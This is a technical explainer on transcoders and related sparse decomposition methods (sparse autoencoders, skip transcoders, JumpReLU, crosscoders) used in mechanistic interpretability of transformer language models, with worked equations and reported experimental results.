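# Transcoders and related methods for decomposing the computations of foundation models

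## Why neural networks need to be decomposed

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates one layer of a larger neural network. The larger network is usually a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and put to many uses, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The transcoder has many more internal units than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers hope that each unit will have a meaning they can state. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs.

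Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the program it runs. Training produces that program by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Behavioural tests show what the trained model does on the inputs that testers chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such tests with mechanistic work, which examines the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes internally for a particular input) to find out how the model produces an output.

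### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of this vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own. The model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it:

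$$x'_t = x_t + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x'_t + \text{MLP}(x'_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$ when it enters the block. The equations omit the normalisation that rescales the vector before each layer. Each layer only adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This lets a researcher ask how much each layer contributed.

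Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The weights $A_{t,s}$ determine which positions the head reads. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $t$ with a "key" vector from each position $s$ up to $t$, then scaling the results so that they sum to one. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A suitable head reads the token that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies information about "Sally" forward, which makes "Sally"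 a likely next word.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x' + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each entry by itself. A common choice is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1x'+b_1)$ is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, and if the sum clears a threshold, the neuron adds its own fixed vector (a column of $W_2$) to the stream in proportion. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Newer models use gated versions of this formula, or split the layer into "experts" of which only some run on a given token.

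After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Why whole layers are too coarse

Researchers can inspect all of this arithmetic, but they lack a way to divide it into parts that a person can understand and to explain how those parts interact to produce a behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, propose a function for each part, and then test the proposal, for instance by altering an activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. The result is a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose edges show how those parts influence one another.

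Layers make poor nodes, although they are the obvious parts to start with. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 blocks, so a graph of its attention and MLP layers would have 192 nodes. In an ordinary transformer like this one, every layer runs on every token of every text. An experiment might show that one MLP layer helps the model recall facts about Paris, but that layer also processes program code and Korean, and the experiment would not show which of the layer's operations helped with the recall.

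Researchers learned to analyze attention sooner than MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues worked out how some small transformers operate, but these had at most two layers and no MLP layers, an omission they called a major weakness. Two years later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) still described a transformer with a single block, including an MLP layer, as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They explained that the space of possible activation vectors grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can survey it unless it can be broken into pieces that make sense separately.

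### Neurons with several meanings

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to what a neural network does, although they seem like its natural pieces and researchers can record, silence or stimulate any of them. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour associated with each of those things.

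The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, that is, a particular pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show how two dimensions can nevertheless hold three concepts. Place three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

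$$w_A=(1,\,0),\qquad w_B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

We store a set of concepts as the sum of their arrows. We read a concept back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow and applying a ReLU. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of $-\tfrac12$, so the stored concepts make the readout of any absent concept negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

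| Concepts present (strength 1 each) | Stored vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,\,0)$ | $1,\,-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac12$ | $1,\,0,\,0$ |
| A and B | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,-1$ | $\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0$ |
| A, B and C | $(0,\,0)$ | $0,\,0,\,0$ | $0,\,0,\,0$ |

A concept is recovered perfectly when it is the only one present. Two concepts together are each recovered at half strength, and three together are indistinguishable from none. The scheme therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This seems a fair assumption about text, since most sentences have nothing to do with HTTP requests or Korean. The two coordinates, taken as neurons, are also polysemantic. The second responds to both B and C, with opposite signs.

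Suppose at most $k$ out of $d$ concepts are present at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the stored vector can recover them from a width of roughly $k\log(d/k)$. A single linear readout that works for every such combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. In both cases the width grows only logarithmically with $d$, so a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold a very large number of concepts.

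Whether language models use superposition is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. If two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, although the directions remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose a network with one on-off neuron faces four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training on next-token prediction thus favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite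 recent findings that MLP neurons are more readable than it would predict.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts do correspond to overlapping directions, the practical problem is to find the directions without knowing the concepts beforehand. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. It has an encoder and a decoder:

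$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The input $h$ is an activation vector from one fixed place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain block. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, and each entry of it is the activation of one feature. A feature, then, is a unit of the learned decomposition. Ideally it matches one understandable concept, but nothing in the definition guarantees this. Each feature has a direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

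$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_i |z_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

over a large sample of text, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two terms.

Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at a token position. A lower L0 gives shorter descriptions but usually a worse reconstruction. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly because the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, so the loss penalizes the sum of the activations' absolute values instead. An SAE could reduce this penalty without becoming sparser by halving every activation and doubling every decoder column, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. Later designs, such as the TopK SAE, avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps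 only the $k$ largest activations for each token, which lets researchers set the sparsity directly, commonly at between 32 and 150 features.

To interpret a feature, a researcher or another language model collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. A more demanding test is to change the feature's activation and see whether the model's output changes as the interpretation predicts.

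SAEs became well known in 2023 and 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described a three-step method of sampling activations, training an SAE on them and interpreting its features. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to the one-block transformer that had seemed opaque. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons, focused their analysis on a dictionary, or full set, of 4,096 learned features, and argued that the typical feature was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron.

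SAEs became much larger in 2024. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter's features were ever active. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of more than 400 SAEs, used more than a fifth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Doubts about SAEs also grew. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and that simple classifiers trained on labelled examples have beaten SAEs at detecting known concepts.

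Feature splitting raises a further doubt. This is when one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones as the dictionary is made larger. A feature for the word "bank", for example, might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Such splits may reflect distinctions in the model, but the sparsity penalty can also produce them on its own. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data made of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features scored better on the combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so finding 34 million features is not evidence that a model has 34 million concepts.

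The same pressure can stop a feature from activating on some of the inputs it should cover. In an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 model, a feature for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short", because a narrower feature for "short" represented the first letter instead.

### From representation to computation

Even a flawless SAE would describe activations at one place in the model. It would list the features present before an MLP layer, and another SAE could list those present after it, but neither contains the computation in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why that computation is hard to recover from the two lists. An SAE feature is typically spread over a great many neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Let $v$ be the direction of a feature before the layer and $u$ the encoder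 vector of an active feature after it. For a ReLU layer, the effect of a small change in the earlier feature on the later one is

$$\sum_j (u\cdot w^{\text{out}}_j)\; g_j(x')\; (w^{\text{in}}_j\cdot v)$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons, $w^{\text{in}}_j$ and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ are a neuron's input and output weights, and $g_j(x')$ equals 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The weights are fixed, but which neurons are on depends on everything else in the residual stream at that moment. The strength of the connection between the two features changes from one input to the next.

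Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one sentence, which shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP layer activates some feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same, or whether the Polish feature can be active in other sentences without activating the later one. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general result but doesn't explain any single sentence. With an SAE on each side of the layer, a researcher can read the features before and after it, but the only complete account of how the layer turns one set into the other is still its thousands of polysemantic neurons.

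## Transcoders: a sparse imitation of one MLP layer

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using its own features in place of those polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described the idea in a short research note in January 2024. The researchers had trained several kinds of sparse network to predict later activations from earlier ones, including one that predicted an MLP layer's output from the residual stream just before it. This network produced interpretable features, though Anthropic could not yet say whether they were better or worse than SAE features. The clearer benefit was that the network's weights connect directly to the residual stream, and through it to the layers before and after. Five months later, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out the consequences and tested them on three language models.

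### The architecture and the training target

Let $x$ be the vector that enters an MLP layer at one token position, which is the residual stream after normalisation. Let $\text{MLP}(x)$ be the vector that the layer adds to the stream. The transcoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

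over a large sample of text, while the language model's own weights stay frozen. Each feature $i$ has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate it. Its decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation $z_i$.

These equations have the same form as those of a classic MLP layer, so a transcoder is a wider MLP layer trained, under a sparsity penalty, to reproduce the output of a narrower one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in interpretability research, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Dunefsky and colleagues made their transcoders 32 times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 24,576 features per layer.

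The equations also look almost exactly like those of an SAE. What differs is the pairing of input and target:

| Network | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP layer's input | $x$ | $x$ |
| SAE on the MLP layer's output | $\text{MLP}(x)$ | $\text{MLP}(x)$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $\text{MLP}(x)$ |

An SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, so with enough active features it could just copy that vector. A transcoder has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, so it must learn a function from one space to another. Its encoder vector $e_i$ detects a pattern in the layer's input, whereas the encoder vector of an SAE trained on the layer's output detects a pattern in that output. Each transcoder feature therefore works as a rule that adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the output when the input contains the pattern $e_i$ detects.

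### Why the connections factor

Take a feature $i$ in the transcoder of one layer and a feature $j$ in the transcoder of a later layer, at the same token position. Before the ReLU, feature $j$ has the value $e_j\cdot x+b_j$, where $x$ is now the input to the later layer. This value is called the pre-activation. Ignore normalisation for a moment. The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have added to it, and the earlier transcoder has added $\sum_i z_i d_i$ plus a constant. The dot product distributes over the sum, so the part of the pre-activation that comes directly from feature $i$ is

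$$e_j\cdot(z_i d_i)=\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Dunefsky and colleagues build their method on this factorisation. The second factor, the virtual weight, contains only trained parameters, so it is the same for every sentence and a researcher can compute it without running the model.

Suppose the earlier feature has decoder vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the later one has encoder vector $(1,\,0)$. The virtual weight is $0.6\times1+0.8\times0=0.6$, whatever the input. If the earlier feature has an activation of 4 in one sentence and 1 in another, it contributes $4\times0.6=2.4$ in the first and $1\times0.6=0.6$ in the second. If nothing else contributes and the later feature has a bias of $-1$, its activation is 1.4 in the first sentence. In the second, the total is $-0.4$, which the ReLU sets to zero. A third feature with encoder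 vector $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ would have a virtual weight of $-0.48+0.48=0$, so the earlier feature could never affect it directly.

Two SAEs with an MLP layer between them do not allow this separation, because one feature's effect on the next passes through every neuron, and which neurons are on depends on the input. For example, suppose the layer has two neurons, and the weights along the path between two features multiply to $+1$ through the first neuron and $-1$ through the second. The earlier feature then promotes the later one with strength 1 when only the first neuron is on, suppresses it equally strongly when only the second is on, and has no effect when both are on, so no single number describes the connection. A transcoder also has nonlinear units, but each one is itself a feature, so the nonlinearity is at the nodes of the circuit and the edges between them are linear.

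The experiment on one sentence left open whether a feature for English surnames would directly promote the same later feature as the one for Polish surnames. A researcher can find out by taking the dot product of the English-surname feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

A virtual weight covers only the direct route from one feature to another, but the earlier feature may also act through features in the layers between them. Normalisation also divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the whole vector. Dunefsky and colleagues treat that scale as a constant for each input. All contributions to a given feature at a given token are then scaled by the same factor, so their order of importance does not change, but the separation into a variable activation and a fixed weight holds only up to this factor. Any part of $\text{MLP}(x)$ that the transcoders fail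 to reproduce also contributes to later features, and no transcoder feature accounts for it.

About 604 million virtual weights connect the transcoders of two GPT-2 small layers, and the 66 pairs of layers in the model have about 40 billion in total. Sparsity keeps the number manageable on any one text. If 50 features are active in each layer, only 2,500 connections between two layers can matter at a given token. The full set is harder to use, partly because some large weights are interference weights, which result from overlapping directions and have no useful role in the model.

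### Through attention heads and back to tokens

A feature may also depend on earlier words, which reach it through attention heads. A head's attention scores $A_{t,s}$ depend on the text in a complicated way, so Dunefsky and colleagues take the scores that the model actually computed on a given prompt and hold them fixed. What remains is the head's copying step, $W_OW_V$, which is linear. A feature $i$ at position $s$ therefore contributes

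$$A_{t,s}\;z_i\;\left(e_j^{\top}W_OW_V\,d_i\right)$$

to a later feature $j$ at position $t$. The last factor is again a fixed number, a virtual weight that runs through the head. To extend the example, let $W_OW_V$ swap the two coordinates. The head turns the decoder vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ into $(0.8,\,0.6)$, whose dot product with $(1,\,0)$ is 0.8. With an activation of 4 and an attention score of 0.5, the contribution is 1.6.

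The same algebra shows what a feature responds to at the earlier position an attention head reads from. The vector $(W_OW_V)^{\top}e_j$ acts as an encoder vector for that position, so it can be compared with the decoder vectors of features there. Dunefsky and colleagues repeat this step, keeping only the largest contributions each time, to trace a feature back through layers and positions to the tokens of the prompt. They list as a limitation that the trace explains what a head copied but not why it attended to that token.

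Every trace ends at the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector $e_j$ with each vector in the table gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores the feature's de-embedding. The highest-scoring tokens are those that most strongly activate the feature by the direct route. If they are all Polish surnames, the feature probably responds to Polish surnames, and the researcher can learn this without searching text for passages that activate it. Researchers can also compute a de-embedding through an attention head by replacing $e_j$ with $(W_OW_V)^{\top}e_j$, which gives the tokens that would activate the feature if the head attended to them.

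The two methods can disagree. Collected passages depend on which texts the researcher searched, whereas a de-embedding covers the whole vocabulary but leaves out everything that earlier layers have added to the stream. A de-embedding therefore suits early-layer features that respond to particular words, but is little help in understanding a deep feature that depends on the topic of a paragraph.

### Evidence from the first transcoders

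An easy factorisation would be of little use if transcoders had unreadable features or reproduced the layer badly. Dunefsky and colleagues tested for both problems in GPT-2 small and in two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained SAEs and transcoders of the same relative width on 60 million tokens, at several strengths of the sparsity penalty. They then replaced the original activations with each reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model predicted the next token. At a given L0, transcoders did about as well as SAEs or better on all three models. The researchers were unable to search exhaustively over training settings, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

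To compare readability, they drew 50 random features from a transcoder on one layer of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the input to the same layer. The two networks were about equally sparse, with L0 values of 44 and 48. The raters saw the passages that activated each feature most strongly, in shuffled order and without knowing which network the feature came from.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
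|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable but "context-free" | 6 | 16 |

With groups of 50, a difference of three interpretable features could easily be due to chance, so the result supports only the claim that transcoders are no less interpretable than SAEs. The last row shows a larger difference in context-free features, which activate on one particular token regardless of the surrounding text. These made up 16 of the SAE's 38 interpretable features but only 6 of the transcoder's 41. A plausible reason is that an SAE on the layer's input has to represent the current token, which is always present, while a transcoder needs features only for what the layer does in response.

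Even if individual features are readable, the circuits they form might not be. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what individual features in GPT-2 small respond to without seeing the text that activated them. They used only the contributions from earlier features, the positions those contributions came from and the de-embeddings. In one case, they traced a feature's activation to a semicolon at the current position and to surnames, years and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside bracketed academic citations, which the hidden passages confirmed. Of the nine case studies they list, five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed.

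This is better evidence than the ratings, because a wrong circuit would have led to a wrong guess. But the sample and the model are both small, and experienced researchers made the guesses by hand. A correct guess also does not confirm every edge in the trace. In the citation example, several clues would have pointed to the same answer even if one of them had been spurious.

In their last test, Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where it favours two-digit endings above 32. Earlier research had traced this behaviour to attention heads that carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, and to late MLP layers that turn it into a preference for later years. For each important transcoder feature in one of these MLP layers, the researchers used the weights to find which starting years activate it and which endings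 it promotes. They found the starting years by de-embedding the feature through the relevant head, and the endings by taking the dot products of its decoder vector with the model's output matrix. An influential feature responds to a range of starting years and raises the scores of the years after that range, as the task requires. The researchers also zeroed all but a few of the layer's features and, separately, all but a few of its neurons. Small sets of features preserved more of the behaviour than equally small sets of neurons.

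### A test with known answers

None of these experiments could compare a transcoder's features with the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct features for GPT-2 small. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a language model whose MLP layers are sparse by design. The five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, at most eight of which are active on any token. The neurons are fairly easy to interpret. The layer's output is therefore a sum of up to eight known vectors, one per active neuron, and a good decomposition should recover those vectors.

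The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer with identical settings, and gave both models the true number of features and the true sparsity. For each neuron, they found the learned decoder vector closest in direction to the neuron's output vector. The similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.010 against 0.038 for the SAE.

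The second result is surprising, since the SAE has the easier problem. Set side by side, the two losses (without a penalty, because both networks had a fixed number of active features) are

$$\lVert y-W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y)\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert y-W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $y$ is the layer's output and TopK keeps the largest activations. The SAE receives $y$ and only has to break it up, and the true output vectors are among the solutions its decoder could represent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE is free to settle on directions that are convenient for describing the outputs, whether or not any neuron writes along them. The transcoder has to predict which vectors will appear from the input alone, and arbitrary directions make that harder.

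The sparse model's MLP layer has the same form as a TopK transcoder, which might have given the transcoder an advantage. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with four and sixteen active features and with two other sparsity schemes, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly. The transcoder still scored higher than the SAE every time, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with four active features. But in every version, a small number of ReLU units produced the output. The experiment therefore shows that transcoders recover a sparse computation better than SAEs do when there is one to recover. Experiments on five-layer models of children's stories cannot establish whether the MLP layers of an ordinary language model contain such a computation.

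### Skip transcoders

A sparse transcoder is badly suited to imitating a linear map. If an MLP layer only multiplied its input by a fixed matrix, the transcoder would need a pair of features for each dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values, because a ReLU feature can only add a non-negative amount of its decoder vector. One feature in each pair would be active on practically every token. In GPT-2 small, copying a full matrix this way takes 1,536 features and an L0 of 768, which is far from sparse.

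Real MLP layers are nonlinear, though parts of their computation may be close to linear. A sparse transcoder has difficulty imitating both those parts and the rest. For a fixed set of active features, a transcoder is a linear function whose rank is at most the number of those features. With 50 active features, a small change in the input can change the output along at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer in GPT-2 small can respond along as many as 768.

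Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed the skip transcoder in 2025 to deal with this. It adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{skip}}x$$

A skip transcoder learns $W_{\text{skip}}$ together with its features. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the matrix starts at zero so that the skip transcoder, like an ordinary one, begins as a constant function. $W_{\text{skip}}$ can then model the linear part of the layer, which leaves the features free to model the nonlinear part.

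Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders with automated scoring. In one test, called fuzzing, a language model receives a description of a feature and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A feature scores well if its description leads to correct judgements. Both kinds of transcoder scored higher on average than SAEs. Ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstructed the output less accurately than SAEs, but adding the skip path removed this disadvantage without lowering the scores. An earlier comparison, which used human ratings and far fewer features, had found transcoders and SAEs roughly equal. The automated scores measure how well a short description predicts where a feature activates, not whether the original layer uses anything like that feature.

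The skip path preserves the factorisation. If feature $i$ comes before a layer with a skip path and feature $j$ comes after it, feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(e_j^{\top}W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$ to feature $j$ along the path, which is again an activation times a fixed number. However, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix with no features, so a researcher can calculate how much influence passes through it but has no interpretable parts to explain what it does.

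Skip transcoders are now available for large open models. On 19 December, Google DeepMind (2025) released a second collection of Gemma Scope tools, with transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) compares versions with and without the skip path and reports that the path lowered reconstruction error at a given L0. It also gives another reason to include the skip path: a concept may be spread over several layers, and a linear path can carry it through a layer without a new feature at every step.

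They also built circuits for one prompt, an unfinished acronym ("The National Data Authority (N"), using a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters. With skip paths, fewer features accounted for a given share of the total influence on the model's answer, which makes explanations shorter. But one prompt is weak evidence, and a circuit can also become shorter because some of the computation has moved into the skip path's matrix, which nobody has interpreted.

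### Which features may be active

The original transcoders inherited the ReLU and the sparsity penalty from SAEs, and with the penalty its tendency to shrink activations. ReLU also makes it hard to separate weak false signals from real ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, illustrate this second problem with a feature whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but still positive, when it is absent. Say the values are 5 and 0.8:

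| Rule | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 0.8 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 1 | 4 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary ReLU lets the false signal through. Lowering the bias removes it but makes the real signal too small. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged, so the threshold determines whether a feature is active without reducing the strength of active features. Each feature has its own learned threshold.

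Learning the threshold takes some care, because on any one token a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never has an effect, so the derivative of the loss is zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, raising the threshold silences the feature on those whose pre-activation lies just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the average loss has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i}=\left(\mathbb E\left[I_i\mid \pi_i=\theta_i\right]-\lambda\right)p_i(\theta_i)$$

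Here $\pi_i$ is the feature's pre-activation, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common values right at the threshold are. The expectation of $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error on tokens at the threshold would increase if the feature were turned off. The constant $\lambda$ is the amount the penalty falls when one fewer feature is active. When $\lambda$ is larger than the expected increase in error, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. In practice, the training procedure estimates the derivative from tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. This makes it possible to penalise L0, the number of active features, instead of the sum of their activations.

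The TopK rule solves the problem more bluntly, by fixing the number of active features in advance. This removes the need for a sparsity penalty, so training minimises only reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the rule to language models and found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones at the same sparsity, with a gap that grew as the SAEs got larger. But TopK uses the same number of features for every token, simple or complex. JumpReLU lets the number vary and avoids the partial sorting that TopK requires. On Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK ones. Both types had more features that were active on over a tenth of all tokens than an older design did, and these features tended to be harder to interpret.

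Both rules carry over to transcoders, since only the target changes. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU throughout, with a penalty that is smallest at a chosen L0 and another that discourages features from being active too often. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses ReLU, in transcoders with 163,840 features each, to study Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* restricts every activation to zero or one, so an active feature contributes exactly its virtual weight, scaled only by normalisation. Binary features got higher interpretability scores but worse reconstruction, and some of them were active on a very large share of tokens. Once the scores were adjusted for how often each feature was active, the continuous versions scored slightly higher.

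The choice of rule affects how to read a circuit, although it doesn't change the virtual weights formula. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active whenever the contributions to it sum to more than a threshold. Under TopK, its value must also be among the k largest, so an earlier feature can switch it off by increasing another feature's value, even if the earlier feature has no direct connection to the feature it switches off.

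The activation rule may also influence which features the transcoder learns. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the trained weights of transcoders with their random starting weights. The transcoders had 262,000 features and were trained on one layer of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Some of the trained features closely matched single neurons of the original layer, and these had turned well away from their starting directions. Among the rest, the TopK transcoders' encoder vectors had moved much less, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. Random directions in a space that large would have a similarity close to zero. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same starting scale, most of the features still in use had rotated substantially. A TopK transcoder can thus reach a good reconstruction error while many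 of its encoder vectors still partly reflect their random starting values.

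## Cross-layer transcoders and the steps they can skip

Researchers usually train one transcoder per layer, and each learns its features separately. When a model carries the same concept through many layers, the transcoders learn it again at each one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives an example from an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, which completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the circuit contained a seven-step path on which every feature stood for Copenhagen. A researcher has to inspect all seven to learn one fact, and if any of them is missing, the trace stops there.

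This repetition has at least two likely causes. Neighbouring layers may each add part of the same feature to the residual stream, which is called cross-layer superposition. Models also seem to amplify old information. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by that length, so a concept written early fades unless later layers keep adding to it.

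### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning one shared set of features for many layers. Let $h^{\ell}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for one token. A crosscoder computes

$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h^{\ell}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h^{\ell}=W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

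Each feature has a single activation per token but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer. It counts as one feature because it is active on the same tokens throughout. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, so the separate vectors mattered.

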